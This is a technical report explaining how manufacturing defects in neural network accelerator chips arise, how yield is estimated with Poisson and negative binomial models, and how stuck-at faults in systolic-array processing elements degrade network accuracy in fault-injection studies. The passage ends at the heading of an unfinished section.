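# Manufacturing defects in neural network accelerators: reliability, chip yield and the cost of tolerating faults

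## Neural network chips, defects and yield

A neural network accelerator is a computer chip built specifically for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of that arithmetic is multiplication followed by addition, so the chip contains thousands of copies of a small circuit called a multiply-accumulate (MAC) unit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Factories make many copies of a chip on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut the wafer into dies, one for each chip. Some dies have defects, such as a short circuit, a broken wire or a poor contact. Yield is the fraction of manufactured chips that the maker can sell. Sadi and Guin (2020), in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, argue that in recent manufacturing processes yield matters as much as speed, power and area, though companies treat their yield figures as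 trade secrets.

A maker may still be able to sell a chip with one broken multiplier out of 65,536, depending on how the multipliers share the work.

### A layer on a systolic array

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … and produces another list, in which output j is

yⱼ = w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + bⱼ

followed by a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The w's are the weights, which training sets; the b's are constants. Doing this for a batch of inputs amounts to multiplying a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, also come down to sums of products. By Sadi and Guin's count, the image classifier ResNet-50 needs 3.7 billion multiply-accumulate operations for a single picture, and such operations make up 90% or more of the computing cost in networks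 of this kind.

Fetching numbers from memory takes more energy than multiplying them, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, their account of Google's first accelerator, the TPU. To reduce fetching, they used a systolic array, a grid of processing elements (PEs) that pass data only to their neighbours, in step with a clock. Each PE is a MAC unit with its registers. The array fetches a number once, then passes it from PE to PE. According to Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, a 256 × 256 array uses each number it fetches more than a hundred times.

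*FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) describes the weight-stationary array, the dominant arrangement in commercial chips. Each processing element (PE) holds one weight in place. Inputs move across the rows from the left, while partial sums move down the columns and leave at the bottom.

In a 2 × 2 array, for example, the top row might hold the weights 1 and 2 and the bottom row 3 and 4. The array receives two inputs, (5, 6) and then (7, 8). The first number of each pair enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one clock cycle later. Because of that delay, the 6 reaches the lower-left PE just as the partial sum 5 arrives from above.

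| Clock cycle | Upper left (weight 1) | Upper right (weight 2) | Lower left (weight 3) | Lower right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The bold numbers are the outputs leaving the array, (23, 34) for the first input and (31, 46) for the second, and they match the result of multiplying the matrices by hand. The work crosses the grid as a diagonal wave, and most of the PEs are idle while the wave enters and leaves. Larger arrays take longer to fill and drain. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) gives the time for a batch of B inputs on an N × N array as 2N + B clock cycles, so a big batch spreads the filling and draining time over many inputs.

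Real arrays are much bigger. The first TPU had a 256 × 256 array, or 65,536 MAC units. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training chips that followed went from two 128 × 128 arrays in 2017 to four 256 × 256 arrays in 2025, or from 32,768 MAC units to 262,144. The eighth generation keeps to the same plan, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*.

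### Why one PE serves many weights

Even an array of 65,536 PEs has far fewer PEs than a network has weights, so software cuts a large weight matrix into tiles the size of the array. It loads one tile, runs the whole batch through it, and then loads the next. Accumulators below the array add up the partial results from the tiles.

In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the weight that links input i to output j always goes to the PE in row i mod N and column j mod N, where "mod" means the remainder after division. On the 2 × 2 array above, a 4 × 4 weight matrix becomes four tiles, and the lower-left PE handles the weights w₂₁, w₂₃, w₄₁ and w₄₃ in turn. A fault in that PE can corrupt the calculations that use any of these four weights, for every input in the batch.

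A speech recognition network in their experiments has layers of 1,845, 2,000, 2,000, 2,000 and 183 neurons. It has about 12 million weights, or about 184 for each PE of a 256 × 256 array. For convolutional layers, they assign input channels to rows and output channels to columns, so all nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter between two channels land on the same PE. *FAT* (2020), a study of training networks for faulty hardware, uses the name "loopback" for designs in which a single array computes the layers one after another. In these designs, each PE contributes to the outputs of several layers, so a single faulty PE can affect more than one layer.

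Even when a chip's PE fault rate (the fraction of its PEs that are faulty) is small, the faults can affect many calculations. The affected calculations are predictable, because anyone who knows which PE is faulty can list every weight it will handle. Several of the remedies depend on this.

### Arrays of independent PEs

Not all accelerators are systolic. Sadi and Guin contrast the tightly coupled systolic grid with looser arrays, in which independent PEs exchange data over an on-chip network and a controller can switch each PE on or off. A faulty PE in such a chip is a modest loss, because the controller can reassign its work to other PEs.

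In a systolic array, data for other PEs must pass through the faulty one, including sums from above and inputs on their way to the right. The classical solution, which Zhang and colleagues trace to the computer scientist H. T. Kung, was to treat the damaged grid as a smaller one and give up a whole row or column for each faulty PE. On a 256 × 256 array, this disables 255 good PEs to remove one faulty one. Replacing only the faulty PE with a spare avoids this waste, but Kundu, Basu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Special Session* that doing so requires complex wiring between the two.

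Designers accept this because the systolic array saves energy and is easier to program in large blocks. A graphics processor, by comparison, has to access its registers or shared memory for every calculation, as Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains. Google's 2026 TPU history quotes the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray, who asked whether one would rather plough a field with two strong oxen or 1,024 chickens. Many small units do have an advantage in yield, because losing one hardly matters.

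### Defects, faults and errors

Engineers distinguish between defects, faults and errors. Li's *Basics of VLSI Testing* defines a defect as an unintended difference between the hardware and its intended design, and a fault as the representation of that defect at the level of the circuit's function. An error is the wrong value that results. But usage varies. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the standard vocabulary published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, counts a production defect as a kind of fault and reserves "failure" for the moment when the user gets incorrect service. In this report, a defect causes a fault, which may or may not cause an error.

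Suppose the small array described earlier has a defect: a particle of metal connects one wire in the lower-left weight register to the supply voltage. If the wire carries the bit worth 8, that bit reads 1 whatever the software writes. Test engineers call a signal fixed at 0 or 1 a stuck-at fault. The weight 3, in binary 0011, becomes 1011, which is 11. The left column then outputs 71 and 95 instead of 23 and 31, while the right column still outputs 34 and 46.

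The damage equals the error in the weight times the input, which is 8 × 6 = 48 for the first input and 8 × 8 = 64 for the second. This is the general formula that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues use for faults in weight registers. The damage stays in one column because each column computes its own sum. A fault in the register that passes the inputs along could instead let the wrong input reach the columns on its right.

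If the lowest bit is stuck at 1 instead, a weight of 3 is unaffected because its lowest bit is already 1. Engineers call such a fault masked. *Exploring Fault-Energy Trade-offs in Approximate DNN Hardware Accelerators* (2021) shows the same contrast in a multiplier whose correct output is 0001. A 1 stuck in the lowest bit leaves the output unchanged, while a 1 stuck in the fourth bit changes it from 1 to 9. Masking depends on the data. When the next tile loads a weight of 2 into the same PE, the stuck lowest bit changes it to 3.

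Stuck-at faults are a rather crude model of real defects. UMBC's *Defect and Faults*, a set of lecture notes, says that fault models are used because real defects are too numerous, and often too complex, to analyse one by one. With the model, engineers can list the faults a test should look for and count how many of them it finds.

Faults also differ in duration. A transient fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, is gone by the next calculation, while a permanent fault stays in the hardware. Zhang and colleagues emphasize this difference because a transient fault may spoil an occasional answer, whereas a permanent one can affect every run of the network. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trace permanent faults to three sources: defects that factory tests missed, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. They add that some defects only slow a signal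 down. The circuit then goes wrong only at certain voltages or clock speeds, so a permanent flaw can look intermittent.

The literature is divided on how much these slow paths matter. Sadi and Guin set them aside, arguing that a timing margin or a lower clock frequency takes care of them, and concentrate on stuck-at faults, which they consider more destructive. Tyagi and colleagues, several of whom work at the chip maker NVIDIA, call timing-dependent faults a critical concern in the newest processes. A lower clock frequency helps once someone knows that a path is slow, but a chip may pass its tests under one set of conditions and then operate under another.

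### Random and systematic defects

Some defects are random. Contamination in the process chambers leaves particles on the wafer. According to Semiconductor Digest, a conducting particle can short neighbouring wires together, and a non-conducting one can break a wire or leave it with a high resistance. These defects can occur anywhere, so a larger circuit has more of them.

Systematic defects come from the design and the manufacturing process together. Lithography, the step that prints the circuit on the silicon with light, reproduces some shapes less reliably than others, and a layout that contains such a shape tends to fail there repeatedly. Sadi and Guin note that these losses generally do not depend on the layout's area. Andrzej Strojwas of the yield-analysis company PDF Solutions said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes* that manufacturers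 using older processes removed most systematic defects before volume production began, but that these defects now persist into early production.

In an array of identical PEs, a random particle usually damages one PE or a few neighbours, but a shape that prints badly inside the PE is present in every copy, and the first TPU has 65,536 of them. Even if only a small share of the copies fail, a handful of spares may not be enough. Sadi and Guin observe that splitting a large chip into several small ones reduces the losses from particles but leaves the individual PEs exposed to systematic defects.

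The effect of a defect also depends on which part of the chip it hits. On the first TPU, the matrix unit, which is the array of MAC units, took up about a quarter of the die, the main on-chip buffer nearly a third, and control logic 2%. If particles fall evenly, only about one in four lands in the matrix unit. Manufacturers have established ways to repair memory, so most work on faulty accelerators, including that of Zhang and colleagues, assumes these repairs and studies faults in the arithmetic circuits.

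### What to do with an imperfect chip

Discarding every die with a fault is the simplest policy, but it is expensive for a chip with this many parts. If each of 65,536 PEs had a one in 100,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the rest, nearly half of all chips would contain at least one faulty PE. Shipping faulty chips unchanged and relying on the network to tolerate the errors is risky. Zhang and colleagues' speech recogniser lost almost half its accuracy with only four faulty MAC units out of 65,536. Kundu and colleagues note that makers generally discard chips with stuck-at faults when the application is safety-critical.

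Several remedies fall between the two policies. The maker can test which faults do real harm and sell the imperfect chips as a lower grade, which is called binning. It can switch off the columns or cores that contain faults and sell a slower chip. It can build in spares, as Google did when it gave the matrix unit of its Ironwood chip a redundant row. Fault-aware pruning needs only a hardware bypass around each bad PE, and sets every weight that the PE would have handled to zero. Fault-aware retraining goes further and trains the network again with the chip's faults in the computation, so that the remaining weights make up for the loss. Memory can use error-correcting codes and spare cells. Full duplication or triplication of the arithmetic would catch or outvote most errors, but Venkatasubramanian and colleagues put the added area at 100 to 200%. Self-tests that continue while the chip is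 in service can find faults that the factory missed.

Most of these remedies need a fault map, the list of faulty PEs on a particular chip. Two dies from the same wafer can have different maps, and a network pruned or retrained for one may produce wrong outputs on the other.

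## Estimating how many chips will be defective

A chip maker can get a fault map only by testing a finished chip. Before that, it can use the die area, A, and the defect density, D, to estimate how many dies will have defects. D is the average number of chip-damaging defects per unit area of silicon, usually given per square centimetre.

### The Poisson yield

The simplest estimate counts a die as good only if it has no defects, and assumes that every defect is equally likely to land anywhere on the wafer. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of notes for a manufacturing course at Berkeley, works out the yield from there. If the wafer has area W, a defect lands on a particular die with probability A/W and misses it with probability 1 − A/W. The wafer has about DW defects, so the probability that all of them miss the die is

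Y = (1 − A/W)^(DW)

When the wafer is much larger than the die, this is almost the same as the Poisson yield:

Y = exp(−AD)

The product AD is the average number of defects per die.

Nvidia's H100 graphics processor has a die of 814 mm², according to *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), an article by Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized AI chips. If the process leaves 0.1 defects per cm², a 300 mm wafer, with an area of about 707 cm², has about 71 defects. Each one misses a given die with probability 0.988, and all 71 miss it with probability 0.44. The short formula gives the same answer, since AD is 8.14 × 0.1 = 0.81 and exp(−0.81) is 0.44. Cerebras counts 72 such dies on a wafer, of which about 32 would be flawless.

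In an immature process with 0.5 defects per cm², the average die has 4.07 defects and the yield drops to 1.7%, or about one flawless die per wafer. A maker that can repair dies, or sell them with some parts switched off, will get many more sellable dies from each wafer.

Under the Poisson formula, the defect densities of separate manufacturing steps add, so the steps' yields multiply. Leachman uses this to calculate what a cleaner step is worth. If engineers remove a source of 0.02 defects per cm² from the mature process above, the yield of the 814 mm² die rises by a factor of exp(8.14 × 0.02), from 44% to 52%.

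### Why clustering raises the yield

Real defects tend to cluster. Some wafers, and some regions of a wafer, are dirtier than others. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* tested a model of this clustering on 77,000 IBM microprocessors. Dies that passed their tests but had many faulty neighbours were more likely to fail early in use.

Yield is higher when defects are clustered, because a second defect on a die that is already bad doesn't ruin another chip. UMBC's lecture notes *Design Verification & Testing* give the example of a wafer of 22 chips, of which 12 are good when the defects are spread out and 17 are good when they are clustered.

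Uneven defect density also raises the average yield of the 814 mm² die. Suppose half of all wafers have no defects and the other half have 0.2 per cm², so that the average is still 0.1. The defect-free wafers yield 100% and the others 20%, for an average of 60%, compared with 44% when every wafer has the average density.

In practice the density varies more smoothly. B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs was the first to average the Poisson yield over a range of densities, Leachman writes. The usual choice today is a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like curve for positive quantities. If the local density x follows a gamma distribution with mean D and shape a, the average yield is

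Y = ∫ exp(−Ax) · (a/D)^a · x^(a−1) · exp(−ax/D) / Γ(a) dx

where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The two exponentials combine into exp(−(A + a/D)x), and the integral comes to (a/D)^a divided by (A + a/D)^a. This simplifies to the negative binomial yield:

Y = (1 + AD/a)^(−a)

The clustering parameter a runs the opposite way from what its name suggests: a small a means strong clustering. By Leachman's account, the formula is practically the Poisson one when a is 10 or more. At a = 5 it is close to a formula of Murphy's, and at a = 1 it becomes 1/(1 + AD), which engineers call the Seeds model. For the 814 mm² die the yields are:

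| Defects per cm² | Average defects per die | Poisson | a = 5 | a = 2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 44% | 47% | 51% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 1.63 | 20% | 24% | 30% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 3.26 | 3.9% | 8.1% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4.07 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 11% | 20% |

In the mature process, going from no clustering to a = 2 raises the yield by about 6 percentage points. In the immature process, the same change increases the yield more than sixfold, from one flawless die per wafer to about eight. Leachman therefore recommends the Poisson formula for small dies or low defect counts, and the negative binomial for large dies if the maker has the data to set a. An engineer can estimate a from the mean m and standard deviation s of the number of defects per die, using a = m²/(s² − m).

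At 0.1 defects per cm², clustering also raises the share of dies with three or more defects from 5% under the Poisson model to 8% with a = 2, which is a problem for a chip that relies on a few spare parts.

The US semiconductor industry's 1997 roadmap adopted the negative binomial formula, according to Semiconductor Digest, which also rearranges it to recover the defect density from a measured yield:

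D = (Y^(−1/a) − 1) · a/A

The defect density inferred from a given yield depends on the clustering parameter a. If half of the 814 mm² dies are flawless, the defect density is 0.085 per cm² under the Poisson model, 0.10 with a = 2 and 0.12 with a = 1. Two companies with identical yields on identical dies could therefore publish different defect densities if they assume different values of a.

### Critical area

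Not every particle does damage. A speck of metal between two distant wires is harmless, while the same speck between two close ones may short them. Engineers account for this with the critical area, which measures how sensitive a layout is to defects. Gupta and Papadopoulou, in *Yield Analysis and Optimization*, define it in two steps. For a defect of radius r, A(r) is the area in which its centre must fall to break the circuit. The critical area is then the average of A(r) over all defect sizes:

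A_c = ∫ A(r) · S(r) dr

Here S(r) is the distribution of defect radii. In the version they describe as typical, S(r) equals r/r₀² up to a radius r₀, roughly the smallest that optical inspection can resolve, and r₀²/r³ above it. Only one defect in 200 therefore has a radius more than ten times r₀.

A simple example is two parallel wires of length L, separated by a gap g. A round speck of metal can touch both wires only if its diameter 2r is larger than the gap and its centre falls in a strip of width 2r − g. If we ignore the ends of the wires, A(r) is L(2r − g). For a gap wider than 2r₀, averaging A(r) over the speck sizes gives a critical area of 2Lr₀²/g, so doubling the gap halves the critical area.

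Real layouts are too complicated for this kind of algebra. The oldest method is to scatter many simulated defects over the layout and calculate the share that cause faults. It is also the most widely used, according to Gupta and Papadopoulou.

The critical area A_c can replace the die area A in the yield formulas, but the defect density D must then count every defect, including the harmless ones. With the full die area, D counts only the defects that break something. Using A_c with a D that counts only those defects discounts the harmless ones twice, so the calculated yield is too high.

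Because critical area depends on wire spacing as well as size, the number of faults in each block of an accelerator may not be proportional to the block's size. A tightly wired array of PEs can have more faults for its size than a block with wider spacing.

### Losses that do not follow the formulas

The methods so far cover random defects. Leachman accounts for systematic losses with a separate factor, the systematic yield Y_S, and multiplies it by the random yield to get the total yield. To estimate the two, an engineer can take a map of good and bad dies and treat each pair of neighbours as a single die of twice the area that works only if both halves work. Groups of three, four or more dies give yields for larger areas. Plotting the logarithm of the yield against area then gives a line whose slope is −D and whose intercept at zero area is the logarithm of Y_S.

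Leachman points out that some problems, such as uneven films near the wafer's edge, hurt large dies more than small ones, so the fit in this method counts part of the damage as random. Another method uses the yield at the best positions on the wafer to estimate what the yield would be with random defects alone. In an example with 755 wafers, the average yield was 43.1%, and Leachman estimated a random yield of 51.8% and a systematic yield of 83.2%. A survey of five chip makers in 2002 and 2003 found systematic and random losses of comparable size. Those were much older processes, but a low yield alone is still poor evidence of a high density of random defects.

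### What companies have published

Makers rarely give a defect density as a number, but Intel and TSMC have. *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A* (Sell, 2024) put the figure for 18A, Intel's newest process in volume production, below 0.40 in September 2024, when Intel planned to launch the process the following year. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others, presented charts at its 2020 symposium showing about 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² for its N5 process, with less than 0.10 expected by the end of that year, according to DV Hardware's *TSMC*.

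TSMC disclosed less about N2, its 2025 process. In April 2025 it said that N2, two quarters before mass production, had a lower defect density than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports this comparison but gives no usable absolute figure. Tom's Hardware's *Gelsinger fires back at recent stories about 18A's poor yields* allows a rough upper limit, because it puts N7 and N5 at about 0.33 defects per cm² three quarters before mass production. If that is right, and if their densities kept falling over the next quarter, N2's defect density was below about 0.33 per cm² in spring 2025.

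Later statements about N2 describe its yield without giving numbers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* says that volume production began at the end of 2025, after TSMC's chief executive had promised "good yield". In *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology*, Nenni (2026) reports from the company's 2026 symposium that the "yield learning curve" has improved.

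TSMC publishes yields for memory test chips. In July 2026 it reported a yield close to 90% for a 256-megabit memory made with A14, a process due in 2028. The yield for N2, an earlier process, was more than 50% in April 2023 and more than 80% a year later. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (2026) warns that the yield of such a chip, which has a highly repetitive layout, does not represent that of a commercial processor. Under the Poisson formula, a 90% yield means an average of 0.105 defects per test chip, but calculating the defect density also requires the chip's area.

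Intel's recent statements are also about trends. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) reported that Intel's chief executive said in May 2026 that 18A yields were improving by 7% to 8% a month, but the yield itself cannot be calculated from that rate alone. In late summer, Intel's finance chief said that defects in 14A, the next process, were falling at the fastest pace since the 22nm process of the early 2010s. TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) adds that inspection has changed since then, so what Intel counts as a defect may have changed too.

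### What analysts and the press estimate

The more specific figures for 2026 come from outside the companies. In July, TechSpot reported on a note by the analyst firm BlueFin Research Partners, which put mature processes at 0.1 to 0.2 defects per cm² and 18A probably near the lower end. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* covers the same note more cautiously. It gives the main finding as yields that vary less from wafer to wafer, which makes production predictable but does not mean that the defect density has reached its target. For 14A, Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* gives a reported 0.5 in June 2026 and a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027. Cerebras's figure for TSMC's 5 nm process, about 0.1 per cm², is also second-hand, since the company qualifies it with "reportedly".

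The range of 0.1 to 0.5 defects per cm² used in the examples above is therefore reasonable, though much of the evidence for it is unofficial. Cutress (2020), in *Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm*, says that a defect density below 0.5 is usually good. Whether it is good enough depends heavily on the size of the die. Tom's Hardware calculated that, at 0.4 defects per cm², the yield would be 68% for a phone processor of about 100 mm² and 9% for an 800 mm² AI chip. Both results match Murphy's formula, so they already allow for some clustering of defects.

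A proper estimate requires the current defect density of each production process, the clustering parameter, the systematic losses and the critical area of each block on the chip. Companies keep most of this information secret. Without the critical areas, nobody outside the company can say precisely how many defects land in the processing elements (PEs).

### From defects to faulty PEs

A rough estimate is still possible. If a PE has area s and the defect density is D, the probability that the PE has at least one defect is 1 − exp(−sD), which is almost exactly sD because a PE is so small. The PE fault rate therefore depends on the size of a PE and the defect density, but not on the number of PEs.

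If a 256 × 256 array takes up a quarter of an 814 mm² die, the same share as on the first TPU, each PE occupies about 0.0031 mm². At the mature process's 0.1 defects per cm², about 0.0003% of PEs are faulty. The average array then has 0.2 faulty PEs, and more than four in five arrays have none. At 0.5 defects per cm², the average rises to about one. Even if the array filled the entire die, it would average 0.81 faulty PEs at 0.1 defects per cm², a rate of 0.0012%.

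Cerebras's own figures show a similar pattern for a very different chip, a wafer-sized processor with 970,000 cores of about 0.05 mm² each. The company expects 46 defects across all the cores. If each defect disables one core, the fault rate is 0.005%. Yet the product ships with 70,000 cores inactive, about 7% of the total, so the number of parts a maker switches off is evidently a poor guide to the number of defects.

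Research papers often test much higher rates, from 1% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested arrays with up to half of their PEs faulty. One per cent of a 256 × 256 array is 655 PEs. Random defects would cause that many faults on the imaginary die only if the process had more than 300 defects per cm², thousands of times the mature level. If control logic took up 2% of the die, as on the first TPU, it would have about 50 defects, and the chip would almost certainly not run.

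So these rates do not describe random manufacturing defects in a large digital array, but they fit some other cases better. In an 8 × 8 array, a single faulty PE is 1.6% of the total. A systematic defect in the PE's layout could also reach such rates, although a maker would normally correct the process before selling the chips. A chip running at too low a voltage may have many PEs that are too slow for the clock, but those can recover when the voltage rises. The closest match is probably analog hardware that computes with resistive memory cells, a less mature technology in which researchers often work with several per cent of cells stuck.

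One defect can also disable more than one PE. A defect should rarely hit two neighbours directly, because a PE on the imaginary die is about 56 micrometres across and most defects are far smaller. A long scratch, which Leachman lists among the causes of die loss, could cross many PEs. Damage to shared wiring is a more likely cause. A break in a clock or control wire that serves a whole column would stop 256 PEs, or 0.4% of the array, and losing three columns would exceed 1%. Even if every defect in the array disabled a full column, the average fault rate in the mature process would be only 0.08%.

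Tests at fault rates of 10% or 50% help find the point at which a remedy stops working, but the practical cases for a digital accelerator are mostly a handful of faulty PEs or a few lost columns. Four faulty PEs were enough to seriously impair Zhang and colleagues' speech recogniser. On the imaginary die at 0.5 defects per cm², about 2% of arrays would have four or more under the Poisson model, and about 5% with a = 2.

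## Measuring what a faulty element does to the network's answers

A chip with one faulty PE may classify images as well as a perfect chip, or it may get nearly all of them wrong. Researchers use fault injection to find out which faults do harm. They create or simulate a fault, run the network, and compare its output with that of a fault-free run on the same inputs.

Many injected faults leave the output unchanged. Some crash the program or trigger an error report, so the operator knows something is wrong. Others change the output without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

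### Simulating gates, registers or software

A gate-level simulation starts from a netlist, the complete list of a circuit's logic gates and the wires between them. The researcher fixes one wire at 0 or 1, and the simulator works out every gate's output in every clock cycle, so the error spreads as it would on the real chip. For example, a stuck wire inside a multiplier may flip several bits of the product for some inputs and none for others.

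A register-level simulation tracks the values in the registers and how each clock cycle changes them, but it leaves out the gates. A researcher can therefore hold one bit of a register at a fixed value, but not a wire inside the multiplier. Even this kind of simulation is slow for a big chip. Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda (2025), in *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs*, estimate that simulating 1,000 faults in a register-level model of a graphics processor (GPU) would take more than 10,000 days, even for a network as small as LeNet.

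Software-level injection changes numbers in the network itself, such as a weight or the output of a layer. It runs at close to the network's normal speed and requires no knowledge of the chip, but it therefore misses some effects of hardware faults. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues point out that a GPU uses the same arithmetic circuits for the network's sums and for managing threads and memory access. A fault in such a circuit can send a correct result to the wrong address, an error that changing a weight cannot reproduce.

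They therefore injected permanent faults at an intermediate level, by altering machine instructions while a real GPU ran the network. Injecting more than 400,000 faults took about 500 hours, or a few seconds each. Faults in the integer multiply-add instruction reduced accuracy by 80%, compared with 20% for its floating-point counterpart. Faults at this level could also do more damage than those injected by the usual method, which corrupts only the network's parameters.

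| Level | What the researcher changes | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | One wire in the netlist | Errors spread as in the real circuit | Extremely slow; requires the full design |
| Register | One bit of a register | Keeps the array's timing and data flow | Slow for large chips; no faults inside a multiplier |
| Instruction | The data of a machine instruction | Seconds per fault; includes wrong addresses | The researcher must assume how a broken circuit alters the data |
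| Software | A weight or a layer's output | Fast; works without the chip | Ignores how the chip shares its circuits |

Some groups combine hardware simulation with fault injection in software. Tyagi and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults in the design of NVIDIA's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 error signatures, meaning which output bits changed and in what pattern. One fault in a matrix-multiplication unit corrupted 3 × 3 patches of the result, always in the same bit, while another in a cache line corrupted a whole row. They then replayed such patterns in fast software to study faults during training.

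### Four faulty MAC units

The usual starting point is a 2018 gate-level experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They converted a 256 × 256 array into a netlist for a 45 nm process, fixed wires inside some MAC units at 0 or 1, and ran a speech recogniser they had trained on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech. With four faulty units, the recogniser's accuracy fell from 74.13% to 39.69%.

Zhang and colleagues compared correct and faulty outputs on an array with eight faulty MAC units. Many of the faulty outputs were much too large, because the faults often changed the high-order bits of a unit's output. This is especially harmful in a classifier, which picks the class with the largest output. The speech recogniser has 183 outputs, each computed in its own column, so if one column always produces a huge number, the recogniser will pick that column's class whatever the speaker says.

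Like most such work, the experiment covered only the arithmetic circuits. Zhang and colleagues left out the control logic because it takes up so little of the chip.

Liu, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *HyCA*, tested a newer network, the image classifier ResNet-18, on a simulated 32 × 32 array. In this design each PE keeps the running sum for one output, instead of holding one weight. It has 64 register bits: 8 for the input, 8 for the weight, 16 for the product and 32 for the sum. Liu and colleagues fixed random register bits at 0 or 1. If each bit is stuck with probability b, the PE fault rate is

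1 − (1 − b)^64

A PE fault rate of 1% corresponds to b = 0.016%, or about ten stuck bits in the whole array, and a single faulty PE is a rate of 0.1%. Each rate was tested with 50 random fault maps. Above 1%, accuracy mostly fell to zero. Results varied widely between maps, and some maps caused a considerable loss of accuracy even at very low rates.

### Why the position of the bit matters

Suppose a PE holds the weight 0.15625 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google developed for neural networks. The format has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and seven fraction bits f. The value is

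(−1)^s × 1.f × 2^(e − 127)

with 1.f in binary. Since 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³, the sign bit is 0, the exponent is 124 (binary 01111100) and the fraction bits are 0100000. Sticking one bit at a time gives these results:

| Stuck bit | Stuck at | Weight becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 1 | 0.1572 |
| Highest fraction bit | 1 | 0.21875 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 0.3125 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 | 0.0000000000000000000085 |
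| Highest exponent bit | 0 | 0.15625 (no change) |
| Highest exponent bit | 1 | 5.3 × 10³⁷ |
| Sign bit | 1 | −0.15625 |

If the weight shrinks to almost nothing, the column loses one of its 256 terms, and the other 255 still give roughly the right sum. If the weight grows to 10³⁷, its term becomes so large that the others have almost no effect on the sum.

The highest exponent bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, which includes most weights and most inputs after normalisation. A fault that sticks this bit at 0 therefore usually has no effect, while one that sticks it at 1 is disastrous. For other exponent bits, the effect depends on the number passing through. If the second-highest bit is stuck at 0, 1.25 becomes 1.25 × 2⁻⁶⁴, but 2.25 is unchanged because that bit is already 0.

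Whole-number formats have no exponent, so the error grows more gradually, doubling with each step up in bit position. *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues, 2020) calculated the probability of a wrong output over all possible inputs for a 4 × 4 array with 4-bit weights. This probability rose with the position of the faulty bit and with the number of layers. The paper also reports a software test that corrupted the weights of a digit recogniser. With the seventh bit stuck, accuracy fell from 97.72% to 10.15% for stuck-at-0 and 11.13% for stuck-at-1, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

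A stuck bit in a running sum can be worse than one in a weight, because the sum has more bits. The longest sums in ResNet-18 add 4,608 products of 8-bit numbers and cannot exceed about 76 million. The second-highest bit of a 32-bit sum is worth 1,074 million. If it sticks at 1, every positive sum in that PE becomes at least 14 times the largest possible correct value.

This probably explains the spread in the results of Liu and colleagues. Suppose a stuck bit is fatal if it is among the top ten bits of the sum, and harmless otherwise. A chip with one random stuck bit out of the 64 in a PE then works about five times out of six. A chip with ten such bits has at least one fatal fault more than 80% of the time.

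### Faults in links and weight registers

The effect also depends on which part of the PE has the stuck bit. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues, 2024) compares three fault locations in a weight-stationary array. As in the earlier 2 × 2 example, a fault in the weight register affects one term in one column, while a fault in the right link, which carries inputs along the row, reaches every column further right. The down link carries the partial sum to the PE below, so a fault there affects only one column but corrupts everything that column has added up so far.

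Each simulation contained a single permanent fault, and the faults covered every bit position in three floating-point formats. The four networks ranged from a small digit recogniser on an 8 × 8 array to VGG16, a large image classifier, on a 256 × 256 array.

Most of these faults had very little effect. Except in down links, stuck fraction bits raised the error rate by less than 1% on average. Most exponent bits stuck at 0 had a similarly small effect, as did stuck sign bits in right links and weight registers. But when the highest exponent bit of one down link stuck at 1, VGG16's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 0.1%, no better than random guessing among its 1,000 classes.

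The simulator runs in software and has no control logic. Its results agree with ordinary matrix multiplication only to about four decimal places, which is precise enough to tell a harmless fault from a fatal one.

### Why some studies find networks robust

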